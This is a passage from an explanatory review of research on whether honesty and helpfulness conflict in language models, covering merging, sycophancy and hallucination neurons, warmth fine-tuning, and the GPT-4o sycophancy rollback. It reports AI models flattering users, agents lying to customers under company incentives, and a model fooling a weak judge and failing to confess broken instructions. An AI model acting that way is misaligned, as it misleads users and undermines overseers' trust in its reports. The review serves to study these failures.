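If the loss measures approval and users approve of flattery, the inner product is negative and subtraction raises the loss. The inner product could be close to zero if the loss instead measures whether users solved their problem, so an experimenter would need to measure both losses.

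### Why a poor merge does not prove a conflict

If a merged model beats the starting model on both honesty and helpfulness, then a single set of weights can improve on both. A failed merge does not rule this out, because there may be better weights that the merging method did not produce.

Two models that behave identically can merge badly. An attention layer compares words by multiplying a query by a key. If one model has a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3, the product is 6. A model with weights of −2 and −3 gives the same product, but averaging the two models sets both weights to zero. Shi and colleagues use this kind of sign change to make weight averaging fail. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point rarely differ this much, which is why averaging them often works.

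However, models that start from the same weights do not always merge well. *LEMUR* (2026) trained two controllers for a simulated running robot from the same initial weights, one on a 60/40 mix of two rewards and the other on a 40/60 mix. Although these objectives largely agree, interpolating between the controllers' weights did not produce good compromises.

The best evidence on how much merging harms language models comes from Yadav and colleagues, who compared merged versions of T5-Base, a small language model, with one trained on all the tasks at once. Separate specialists averaged 82.8% on their own tasks, and the jointly trained model scored 83.6%. Simply averaging the specialists' weights gave a model that scored only 65.9%, and the best merge reached 73.9%. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from merging, since a single model of the same size could do the tasks about as well as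 the specialists.

How the specialists were trained also affects the merge. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) changed only the procedure for training adapters on Llama-2-7B, and the merged model's accuracy rose from 47% to 59%. Because the tasks stayed the same, the accuracy lost in the original merge cannot measure how far they conflict. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly obtained smoother compromises between helpfulness and verbosity by changing the fine-tuning method.

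Shi and colleagues give a theoretical reason for these failures. They prove that the best model for a weighted reward need not lie anywhere between the weights of the specialists, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the same result. Combining the specialists' predictions does not have this problem. Suppose each specialist has reached the RLHF optimum for its own reward, $r_H$ for honesty or $r_U$ for helpfulness, from the same starting model $q$. Multiplying their probabilities for an answer $y$, each raised to the power of its weight, gives

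$$p_H(y)^{w}\,p_U(y)^{1-w} \;\propto\; q(y)\,e^{s\,\left(w\,r_H(y)\,+\,(1-w)\,r_U(y)\right)}$$

which is exactly the optimum for the weighted reward. If the honesty specialist endorses the brain myth 10% of the time and a specialist trained for approval does so 80% of the time, equal weights give 40%. Training on the average of the two rewards would give the same share, whereas averaging the weights might not.

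In practice, their method approximates the rule by applying it one word at a time, and it requires running every specialist model. With models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, its outputs scored 12.8% higher on reward than those from averaging the weights. Both approaches used the same specialists, so the conflict between their objectives cannot explain the difference.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments on Mistral, merging with DELLA and sign selection lowered honesty by 6 points. Training on Hummer's data mixture lowered it by only 0.1 points and raised helpfulness by 1.9%, although Hummer had filtered out some of the conflicting data. A single Mistral model could therefore become more helpful while keeping nearly all its honesty, even though this merge did not.

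## Neurons and internal directions shared by compliance and untruthfulness

Training and merging experiments treat the network as a whole and measure how it answers. Interpretability researchers look inside the network for parts that affect both how readily it complies and how truthful it is. Training that alters such a part to improve one of these behaviors could also change the other.

### Finding a component or a direction

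A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called activations, which every layer updates. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward neurons then process each token separately. Each neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the token's list.

To find the components behind a behaviour, researchers record the components' activity in examples with and without the behaviour and train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. This shows only a correlation, so they test for a causal effect by switching the chosen components off or amplifying them and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They can also retrain those components while keeping the rest of the model frozen.

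Other researchers look for a direction, which is a pattern across all the activations. They average the activations over examples of the behaviour and subtract the average over examples without it. If flattering answers average (3, 1) and candid ones (1, 1), the direction for flattery is (2, 0). Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes should produce more flattery, and subtracting it should produce less. This is called steering.

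Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, as they do with gradients. Even when the cosine is zero, steering along one direction can change the behaviour linked to the other, because later layers process the activations non-linearly.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six open models trivia questions ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without ever declining. For each neuron $j$, they measured its share of the layer's output on the words that contained the answer:

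$$\frac{\lVert z_j w_j \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $z_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_j$ is the fixed vector it adds, and $h$ is the combined output of all the feed-forward neurons in the layer. Gao and colleagues then trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from these shares, using a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero so that it relies on very few neurons. They call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons, which made up at most 0.035% of the neurons in any model.

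On new trivia questions, this classifier correctly classified 70–84% of answers, compared with 56–68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. It also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, such as the maker of a medicine that doesn't exist, it scored 72–97% on five models but only 43% on Llama-3.1-8B, where the random-neuron classifier scored 51%.

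To test what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues scaled their activations from zero to three times the normal level and measured four kinds of compliance:

- answering a question that rests on a false premise
- following false information in a supplied passage
- abandoning a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?"
- giving harmful help in response to a prompt designed to bypass safety training

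Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor, though not steadily in every model. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of scaling, raising the factor from zero to three adds only about 7 to 9 points.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to identifying a component shared by compliance and untruthfulness. But one of their tests counts following a supplied passage as compliance, although users often want this and the test itself scores it as correct. A general readiness to answer could also raise all four compliance scores, and none of them measures ordinary helpfulness. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing the neurons is not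 enough to reduce hallucination while keeping the model useful.

They also traced the neurons to pretraining. Classifiers trained on the finished models also worked on the versions from before instruction tuning, and tuning had changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. Preference training therefore did not create the hallucination signal, but it may have changed how the model uses it. The scaling experiments covered only the finished models, so the link to compliance could have formed after pretraining.

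### How specific are the neurons?

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Detection worked again, but the choice of neurons was partly arbitrary. Across three question sets, the classifiers for Gemma 3 4B selected 22 neurons, none of which appeared in all three selections. Of the 22, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier had not selected. When two neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other.

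Even so, a classifier trained on one question set always beat chance on the others, including those where a separate search had picked entirely different neurons. The signal is therefore shared across question sets but spread over many neurons. Freezing or removing a short list of H-neurons would leave others that carry a similar signal.

Switching off nine hallucination neurons (H-neurons) lowered Gemma's trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the drop is specific to the H-neurons. Accuracy could fall even if suppression reduced hallucination, because Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers and a model more willing to admit ignorance would refuse more often. Suppression could also have lowered accuracy by damaging the model's general abilities, which they did not test.

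The signal carries over less well to other kinds of task. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on five models in six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and insecure code. They measured how often a classifier ranked a random wrong answer above a random right one, where chance is 0.5. The average was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. They count any wrong answer as a hallucination, even misjudging the sentiment of a financial sentence, so some of the drop may come from mixing fabricated facts with other mistakes.

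### Retraining a few attention heads

In an earlier study, *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for sycophancy in attention heads. After a model answered a question, they challenged it with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They then replaced one head's output with the output it produced when the user agreed, and measured how much less likely the model became to begin its reply with "Apologies". In Llama-2-13B, about 4% of the heads had a notable effect. As they disabled these heads one after another, the share of replies with an apology fell from 100% to 18%.

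Their method, pinpoint tuning, retrains only the most influential heads. The training examples show a model keeping its correct answers and revising its wrong ones. The table gives results for Llama-2-13B as percentages. "Refuses to apologise" and "keeps correct answer" describe how the model responds to the challenge, and the last column gives its score on a school mathematics test.

| Training | Refuses to apologise | Keeps correct answer | Mathematics |
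|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 18.9 | 33.9 |
| All weights | 61.6 | 84.1 | 25.3 |
| 64 most influential heads | 71.9 | 86.7 | 35.5 |
| 64 random heads | 60.1 | 74.1 | not reported |
| Adapter (LoRA) | 70.0 | 79.7 | 37.9 |

Sycophancy fell substantially without any loss in mathematics, so the conflict seen after training all the weights was avoidable. Limiting the number of weights trained seems to have mattered more than choosing the right ones. Training random heads produced about four fifths of the improvement on both measures of sycophancy, and an ordinary adapter preserved mathematics at least as well.

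The improvement also barely extended to other kinds of sycophancy. On questions that test whether a model adopts the user's opinions, the share of matching answers fell only from 83.5% to 81.3%. Training all the weights gave a similar result (80.7%).

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes two later studies that searched for the components involved in sycophancy. One traced sycophancy to particular layers. The other found that classifiers could detect it in attention heads and feed-forward layers but that steering along a classifier's direction had limited effect.

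### Separate directions for different kinds of agreement

Agreeing with a user is often honest and helpful, so it matters whether a model can stop endorsing false claims without also refusing to confirm true ones. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and exaggerated praise. They used arithmetic and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view. Agreeing with a false claim therefore contradicted the answer the model would otherwise give, which makes this a better test of honesty than most.

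In early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. Since the two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the user's claim is true, the direction that separates them may partly represent truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not determine how these directions relate to honesty.

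Steering Qwen3-30B towards sycophantic agreement raised it by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the other two behaviours changed by at most 1.0 point on average. The behaviours may be less separate than they appear here. Before steering, the model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so genuine agreement could not rise and sycophantic agreement could hardly fall. Even if the vector made the model more agreeable in general, only sycophantic agreement would still have increased.

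A harder test, using TruthfulQA questions with a suggested answer, gives better evidence because 49.8% of the model's replies agreed with misinformation before steering, so steering could either raise or lower sycophancy. Steering along the sycophancy direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as genuine agreement, while steering along the genuine agreement direction changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as sycophantic agreement. The two behaviors are therefore partly separable, which suggests that a model could become less sycophantic without an equal drop in its willingness to confirm true claims.

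Baez and colleagues divided sycophantic agreement further, into factual and opinion sycophancy. In their factual examples, the model corrects a false claim, then accepts it after the user objects. In the opinion examples, it gives up a neutral position and endorses the user's view. The cosine between the directions for the two types was +0.84 in Gemma-3-12B but −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier trained on factual sycophancy scored 0.91 on opinion sycophancy in Gemma but 0.61 in Llama (chance is 0.5).

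Steering Llama with a separate vector for each kind of sycophancy worked better than using one combined vector. The lowest rate of opinion sycophancy fell from 14% to 7%, and the lowest rate of factual sycophancy from 11% to 9%. The two behaviours were not independent, despite the negative cosine. Steering with the factual vector changed opinion sycophancy by 19 percentage points, compared with 59 for the opinion vector.

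### Warmth and compliance in four models

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured the angle between a direction for warmth and one for compliance. Compliance here means answering harmful requests, not agreeing with false claims, so the result bears on honesty only by analogy. The table shows the average absolute cosine.

| Model | Before training | After training on warm replies |
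|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.846 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.049 | 0.021 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.028 | 0.021 |

Judging by these values, warmth and compliance are nearly the same thing inside Llama but almost unrelated in the other models. Part of this difference may come from the measurement. Cheung and Yang built the compliance direction from requests that Llama had answered or refused and used the same labels for all four models, so the direction reflects only Llama's behaviour. Llama also had little safety training and refused so rarely that they found only 54 refusals to compare with 100 harmful answers.

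Cheung and Yang found that ordinary warmth training lowered the cosine between the warmth and compliance directions in every model, although they suggest in their discussion that it tightens the link between the two. Qwen and SmolLM3 still became more likely to answer harmful requests. The smaller overlap therefore did not make these two models safer, and the behavioural effects of warmth training need a separate explanation.

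### Persona vectors and the training signal

Directions can also help to predict or control what a model learns from its training data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. To make one, a developer prompts the model to show the trait and then its opposite, and subtracts the average activations for the opposite from those for the trait. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) used these vectors to study how to prevent a model from learning a trait present in its data.

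One method, preventative steering, adds the trait's vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. The vector already pushes the model towards the trait, so training needs to change the weights less in that direction. Another method, inoculation prompting, adds to each training prompt an instruction to show the trait, then leaves the instruction out after training.

Training Qwen2.5-7B on sycophantic answers raised its sycophancy score to 94.1 out of 100, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. Adding the sycophancy vector at a strength of 1.5 limited the score to 56.2. Inoculation prompts limited it to an average of 5.6 across nine prompts, each used one at a time. Steering was less effective against hallucination, where the hallucination vector lowered the score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

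Grant and colleagues also measured whether the training signal pushed activations along each persona vector. For sycophancy, the cosine at the start of training was −0.0013, a very slight push away from the trait, yet training on the same data made the model highly sycophantic. As with the gradient measurements on Datalog, the initial measurement predicted the final result poorly.

They then tried to prevent one trait with the vector for another. A vector for "evil", meaning an intent to harm or manipulate, lowered the sycophancy score after training on sycophantic data from 94.1 to 59.2. At the same strength, the sycophancy vector lowered the evil score after training on evil data only from 91.7 to 81.4. The angle between two vectors is the same in either order, so it could not have predicted this difference. The training signal, measured with each vector in place, did predict it. This experiment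 paired sycophancy only with evil, so it does not show whether training on sycophantic data also causes hallucination.

### Activations are not weights

Two behaviours can use the same direction in the activations without much interference in training. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is then $\delta x^{\top}$. For one token from an honesty example and one from a helpfulness example, the inner product of the weight gradients is

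$$(\delta_H \cdot \delta_U)\,(x_H \cdot x_U)$$

The weight gradients therefore conflict strongly only if the two losses push the layer's output in opposing directions and the layer receives similar inputs. If the output gradients have a cosine of −0.8 and the inputs have a cosine of 0.9, the weight gradients have a cosine of −0.72. If the input cosine is only 0.05, the weight-gradient cosine is −0.04. Agreeing with a holiday plan and agreeing with the brain myth could share an "agreement" direction and still depend on largely separate changes to the weights. Real gradients combine contributions from many tokens and layers, which a single angle between two average activations cannot represent.

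A behaviour can also change while the representation behind it remains. In Bottman and Oblomkov's models, activations still separated true from false after the answers had stopped doing so. If two aims share a component, they can interfere, but training may still be able to separate them, just as the two kinds of agreement separate in the later layers of Qwen3-30B.

### A design that could test honesty

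A more direct experiment could follow the method of Tanwar and Atanasova, who studied helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained one reward model for each aim and a third for both, using small GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models. In each single-aim model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on data for that aim. Of the neurons selected in either model, about 50% were selected in both, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons per layer.

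Switching off the shared neurons in the combined model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one aim lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. With an overlap of 50%, the shared group is about twice as large as either specific group, but that is not enough to explain the much larger drops in accuracy.

Tanwar and Atanasova tested whether the shared important neurons serve both aims equally well by copying their activations from each specialist into the combined model. They scored the result +1 when both copies changed performance in the same direction and −1 when they changed it in opposite directions. The shared neurons averaged −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, versus +0.38 for random neurons. They averaged only −0.04 on helpfulness tasks, so the evidence for a conflict comes almost entirely from the harmlessness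 tasks.

An honesty version would need one reward model trained on users' approval, another trained to penalise statements that contradict the answering model's beliefs, and a third trained on both. The test prompts should include some where approval and honesty favour different answers, such as the brain myth, and some where they favour the same answer, such as the spreadsheet error. If the copied activations had opposite effects only on the first kind of prompt, the shared neurons would reflect a conflict between the rewards. Opposite effects on both kinds would suggest that the two aims interfere inside the network even when the same answer satisfies both.

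## Experiments that change the training data or the reward

If the trade-off between honesty and helpfulness comes from rewards and datasets, changing either should shrink it. An experiment can test this directly if it changes only one thing at a time, but this is difficult in practice. Researchers who rewrite training answers in a friendlier tone must also fine-tune a model on them, and fine-tuning can lower accuracy whatever the tone. There is a dispute about whether warm language models became less accurate because of the tone or the fine-tuning.

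### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) that models trained to sound warmer make more factual errors and agree more often with false beliefs. Their revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), extends the main control to a third model. The figures here come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

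The researchers took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 answers in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validation. They instructed it to keep the meaning and the facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers. Nothing in this training explicitly rewarded agreement or false statements. However, the researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten messages, so the rewriting may have softened corrections in some of the others.

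The researchers tested the models on TruthfulQA, trivia questions, medical exam questions and 125 disinformation prompts from MASK, and GPT-4o marked the replies. The warm models' error rates were higher than the original models' by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The researchers then added a sentence to each question, such as a statement of sadness or a wrong guess at the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

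| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An emotional statement | 8.9 |
| A statement of sadness | 11.9 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotional statement | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several regressions, so small differences between the rows mean little. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst-affected combinations of model and question.

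The errors do not look like general damage. Scores on a school mathematics test and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The models may therefore still have known some of the answers they got wrong, which would make those errors dishonest. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test what the models believed, so their results establish only a loss of truthfulness. They also trained for warmth, a style that users may like, rather than for helpfulness.

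### Cold answers as a control

To separate the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. They were consistently lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was significant in 79% of conditions. In the 2025 version, which had cold results for only two models, the difference was significant in around 90% of conditions.

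The warm and cold versions of GPT-4o, the model the researchers added, are the least closely matched of the three pairs. OpenAI's fine-tuning service hides the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and only lets customers scale it up or down. The researchers used a multiplier of 0.25 for the warm version and 0.1 for the cold one, because cold training was less stable. Smaller steps would probably do less damage whatever the tone. Qwen-32B and Llama-70B provide a better comparison because each was trained with identical settings for both tones.

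Prompting these three models to be warm, without any training, also reduced accuracy, though by a smaller amount and less consistently. When users stated a false belief, performance fell by up to 14 points on Qwen-32B and 12 on Llama-70B. A prompt changes no weights, so interference between gradients during warmth training cannot explain these drops. The models must already have associated a warm manner with less accurate answers, perhaps because, in the text they learned from, people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting each other.

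### The same conversations with the tone left alone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the cold control is not enough. They built a larger version of the dataset from the same source, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about eight billion parameters. One version of the data kept ChatGPT's original answers and another used the warmth instructions from the earlier study. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points, after training on the original answers ("plain") and on the warm ones.

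| Test | Llama, plain | Llama, warm | Qwen3, plain | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, plain | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Medical exam | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| MASK honesty | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

Averaged over the three factual tests and the three models, both kinds of training lowered scores by about 6 points. This is close to the average loss that Ibrahim and colleagues attributed to warmth, but here the loss also appeared when the tone had not changed. Shi and colleagues attribute it mainly to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the tests. The training data are long conversations on many subjects, while the tests are single questions with definite answers. A model that learns to produce such conversations can get worse at answering such questions.

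### Comparing the two controls

Comparing the warm models with the cold control cannot measure the effect of warmth relative to an ordinary tone, because the two tones are opposites. For example, if fine-tuning on these conversations lowers accuracy by 5 points and a cold, direct style raises it by 5, the cold models would show no change. The whole loss in the warm models would then wrongly appear to come from warmth.

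Training on the original answers avoids this problem, but a second model had rewritten the warm answers and may have improved them in other ways, which could hide any harm caused by warmth.

Both results may be correct, because the studies trained different models. The cold control covered Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o, while Shi and colleagues used much smaller models. Only Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a cold version of it. It was also the only model whose MMLU score fell, a sign that fine-tuning damages small models more easily. Shi and colleagues also trained for roughly 500 steps instead of 200, at twice the learning rate.

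The tests differed too. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and the medical exam. They marked trivia answers by exact match, which can reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. They did not add a user's false belief to these questions, although this was one of the conditions in which warm models had done worst.

Their separate sycophancy test covers philosophy, language research and politics, where a model can agree with the user without saying anything false. The three models already chose the user's view 94–96% of the time before training, so their scores had little room to rise. The new control casts doubt on the general loss of accuracy, at least in small models, but it barely tests the increase in agreement with false beliefs.

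A decisive experiment would be to train three copies of one large model with identical settings, one each on the cold, original and warm answers, and test all three on questions that include a false belief.

### Warm training on data that match the tests

Shi and colleagues next tried to remove the distribution shift. They collected 4,803 prompts, mostly from the training portions of datasets that resemble their tests, and had GPT-4o write two sets of answers. One set was warm throughout. The other matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

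Most of the losses disappeared. Warm training lowered TruthfulQA scores by at most 2 points and trivia scores by at most 3, but honesty scores on MASK fell in all three models. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 68 | 55 | 62 |

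Shi and colleagues conclude that warmth is not the root cause of unreliability, but these scores do not rule out that uniform warmth makes models less honest. Matching the tone to the task gave a better result in every model.

MASK had only 125 items, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 6 points if the scores are independent. Llama's drop of 23 points is nearly four times the standard error, DeepSeek's drop of 13 is about twice it, and Qwen3's drop of 9 could be chance. The advantage of the matched tone is clear for Qwen3 (29 points), fairly clear for Llama (15) and uncertain for DeepSeek (7). Training unrelated to honesty also changes MASK scores a lot. Qwen3 gained 32 points from training on the original ChatGPT conversations, and nobody has explained why.

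This experiment had no version with a neutral tone, so some of the drop may come from the training itself. Even the matched tone lowered honesty in Llama and DeepSeek. The two sets of answers may also have differed in content. GPT-4o wrote them from scratch, and the instruction to be warm may have led it to concede points that the firm version corrected. If so, the models learned some dishonesty directly from the dataset.

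Lower honesty on MASK after warm training could mean that the model is more willing to do what the user asks. One MASK prompt, for example, requests a persuasive article arguing that the 1969 moon landing was a hoax, and refusing to write it does not count as a lie.

Adding an emotional sentence to the prompts raised MASK honesty by 5 to 24 points in each of the six model versions tested. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion makes the models more careful. It may instead distract them from the task. Llama sometimes responded to distressed medical questions with crisis-support resources rather than an answer, and a model that did the same when asked to write a hoax article would score as honest.

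### Asking for warmth and accuracy together

Without doing any training, Shi and colleagues also compared system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model. In their "accuracy first" prompt, they told the model to be warm where appropriate but not to agree with wrong claims. The table compares this prompt with a plain one and one that made emotional connection the highest priority. Honesty is the MASK score, and empathy is GPT-4o's rating, from 1 to 5, of replies to counselling questions.

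| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini honesty (%) | GPT-4o-mini empathy | Llama honesty (%) | Llama empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12 | 3.67 | 50 | 3.47 |
| Accuracy first | 66 | 3.79 | 85 | 3.78 |
| Emotional connection first | 51 | 4.73 | 48 | 4.69 |

The accuracy-first prompt, which added only a few sentences of instruction, made both models more honest and slightly more empathetic than the plain prompt did, so with the plain prompt they were not on the Pareto front for these two measures. Switching from "accuracy first" to "emotional connection first" still made the models more empathetic but less honest, especially Llama. A better prompt might reduce this trade-off too, but none of the eight that Shi and colleagues tried scored highest on both measures.

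Changing the reward gave a less encouraging result. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using a judge model that scored responses mainly on empathy. The judge also gave some credit for accuracy but had no reference answers to check against. After 500 steps, the empathy rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92. MASK honesty fell from 26% to 20% and trivia accuracy from 35% to 29%, while TruthfulQA stayed at 77%. This was a single run, and the fall in honesty is no larger than the standard error.

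### Rewarding an outcome that favours lying

The warmth experiments changed style and gave the model no explicit incentive to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) adds one. A model acts as a customer-service agent for a company that would rather not give customers what they are owed, such as a refund to their card. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question to check that it knows what the customer is entitled to, and they score only the cases it gets right. The agent then receives private instructions that favour the company's preferred outcome but never mention lying. A judge model counts a lie only if it can quote a false claim from the agent's messages.

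With the incentive, the share of conversations with a lie ranged from 0% to 54% across 18 models. GPT-5.5 never lied and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of its conversations. Without the incentive, no model with reported results exceeded 2.1%, so the incentive caused most of the lies.

The researchers then trained two open models in opposite directions. Business-directed training rewarded conversations that ended as the company wanted, and honesty-directed training rewarded conversations where the customer got what they were owed. Fine-tuning trained the models to imitate the rewarded conversations, while DPO used them as the preferred answers. Brackets show the 95% interval for the change from baseline, in percentage points.

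| Training | Llama-3.1-8B lies (%) | Qwen3.5-27B lies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 21 |
| Business, fine-tuning | 52 (−8 to +9) | 23 (−15 to +18) |
| Business, DPO | 50 (−8 to +8) | 25 (−15 to +23) |
| Honesty, fine-tuning | 40 (−18 to −3) | 18 (−19 to +14) |
| Honesty, DPO | 45 (−14 to +2) | 17 (−20 to +12) |

Qwen's lying rates all moved in the expected direction, but the interval for every change includes zero by a wide margin, so these results establish nothing on their own. The only clear change is that Llama's lying rate fell 11 points after honesty-directed fine-tuning. Even this result needs some caution, because the study made 14 comparisons of lying rates, and chance alone would produce at least one clear result about half the time.

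The lack of an increase after business-directed training does not show that such rewards are safe. Llama reached the company's preferred outcome in 10% of its initial conversations and the outcome the customer was owed in 49%, so business-directed training had far fewer successes to reinforce. The reward also depended on how the conversation ended, regardless of whether the agent had lied.

The researchers also trained Llama on the judge's verdict about each conversation, to target lying directly. Rewarding lies raised the lying rate by 5 to 8 points and rewarding honesty lowered it by 1 to 2, but again all the intervals include zero. The training was light, and the researchers did not tune its settings.

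The experiment tests whether a reward can change how often a model contradicts something it has just shown it knows, which the warmth studies mostly did not measure. It does not test a conflict between honesty and helpfulness to the user, because lying in this setting helps the company and harms the user. In most of the scored cases, the honest answer also gets customers what they need.

### Confessions

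A developer can reward honesty in a separate output instead of balancing it against other aims in one reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of this idea on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

The model first answers the user as usual, and its reward for that answer combines correctness, helpfulness, style, safety and other qualities. It then receives a further message prompting it to write a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the answer.

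In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without making the counts match. In the confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half the cases and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. According to OpenAI, most of the failures to confess came from honest confusion, such as the model not realising that it had made a mistake.

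OpenAI also trained a model using a weak judge, which the model could fool, to score both its answers and its confessions. During training, the weak judge rated the answers higher while a stronger evaluator rated them lower. The confessions improved over the same period, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account supported by evidence is easier to produce than a false one that would convince the judge. This may not hold for a more capable model, or for misconduct that leaves little evidence.

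The experiment supports the view that dishonesty depends on how developers combine rewards, since the same model could mislead in its answer and tell the truth in its confession. But both outputs come from the same weights even when they are rewarded separately, so an update that makes confessions more honest can also improve or worsen the answers. This coupling could be measured the way Bottman and Oblomkov measured it between buggy and correct programs.

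Confessions report bad behaviour without preventing it, so a user who reads only the answer can still be misled. A penalty for agreement, by contrast, would act on the answer itself. OpenAI calls its work a proof of concept and used relatively little data and computation.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of a changed reward was a product release rather than an experiment. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

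The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed the training data and how memory was used. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

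Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The covariance theorem shows how such changes could still increase agreement with false beliefs when combined. Suppose the primary reward scores corrections 0.3 higher than endorsements of a false belief, and each of two changes adds 0.2 in favour of endorsements. With only one change, corrections still score 0.1 higher, so training reduces agreement. With both, endorsements score 0.1 higher, so training increases it. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its reward weights.

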